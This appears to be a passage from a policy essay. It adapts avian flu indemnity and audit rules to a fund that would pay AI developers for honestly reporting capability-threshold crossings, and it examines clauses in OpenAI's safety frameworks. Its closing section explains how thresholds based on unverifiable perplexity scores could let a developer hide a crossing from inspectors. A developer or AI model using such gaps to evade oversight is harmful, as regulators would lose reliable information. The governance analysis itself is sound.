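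The next outbreak showed that this wasn't enough. From 2022 to November 2024, the government spent $1.25 billion on indemnity and compensation, including about $227 million in indemnity for farms infected more than once. Sixty-seven commercial farms were infected at least twice, and 19 of those at least three times. The government worried that producers might neglect biosecurity because they expected indemnity to keep covering their losses.

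Those figures are consistent with moral hazard but don't prove it. Wild birds were the main source of infection, and farms near wetlands or other infected farms were at greater risk however careful their owners were. The government accepts that even a farm with perfect precautions can be reinfected. The figures also don't show how many farmers delayed reporting, so they are more useful for judging the danger of paying too much than of paying too little.

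Since December 31, 2024, a large farm that has had the disease must pass an audit before it restocks to qualify for compensation for the new birds. An auditor normally inspects the farm in person, and the farm must then pass a video audit every six months until its state is free of the disease. Farms in the outer part of the control area around an outbreak also need a recent audit before they bring in birds. Farmers who move birds into the inner part get no compensation if those birds become infected within 14 days after officials lift the controls. APHIS, the agency in charge, later reopened the rule for public comment and promised a further document, but the audit conditions were still in force in June 2026.

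The evidence for audits is encouraging but limited. According to the Federal Register, previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit had no new infection in the 180 days after the audit and restocking. But farmers who volunteer are probably more careful than those who don't, and the rule doesn't include the number of volunteers.

Two details of eCFR's *Highly pathogenic avian influenza; conditions for payment* would be useful for an AI fund. First, it separates the auditor, usually a state employee, from the federal reviewer who makes the final decision, and it gives farmers 14 days to challenge a failed audit. Second, a pass lapses early if a farm changes its biosecurity plan, coordinator, ownership or infrastructure. An AI developer's pass could similarly lapse whenever the developer started a much larger training run or changed its security arrangements. Even without such changes,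 six months would probably be too long for a pass to last, given how fast models improve.

England also pays for prevention directly. FarmingUK's *Poultry keepers offered £430 biosecurity reviews* describes a grant that covers a vet's visit and the keeper's time, for up to three reviews per site. The grant doesn't cover improvements the vet recommends. An AI fund could likewise pay for outside tests regardless of the results. Companies could then no longer use cost as an excuse not to test, though they would still fear what the tests might find.

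### Evidence from AI companies

No trigger has yet halted a developer, so the evidence from AI is indirect. A clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. This is the clearest written sign that rivals' behavior affects safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and 80,000 Hours cites it as evidence that no company wants to slow down first.

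The clause is narrower than that reading suggests. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause shows that OpenAI didn't want to bear the full burden of caution alone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would conceal a crossing, since the company committed to announcing any adjustment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, and it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

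Other evidence suggests that developers may be cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. But under OpenAI's own rules, a crossing has usually led to stronger safeguards rather than a long halt. A company will report without payment when *V* is small, so this record doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it stood to lose $10 billion. The framework also calls the decision a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. That is sensible, since no single test is reliable, but it means OpenAI could interpret the evidence in its own favor when the stakes are higher.

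InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says OpenAI has since described its own pause as accepting a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposes shared standards so that developers who take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage. In the formula, this would reduce *V* instead of raising *K*.

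But OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which could make a crossing easier to hide. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. If a trigger relied on scores like these and inspectors found only one hidden crossing in ten, the regulator in the first example would have to compensate A for at least $8.6 billion of its $10 billion loss to make honesty worthwhile.
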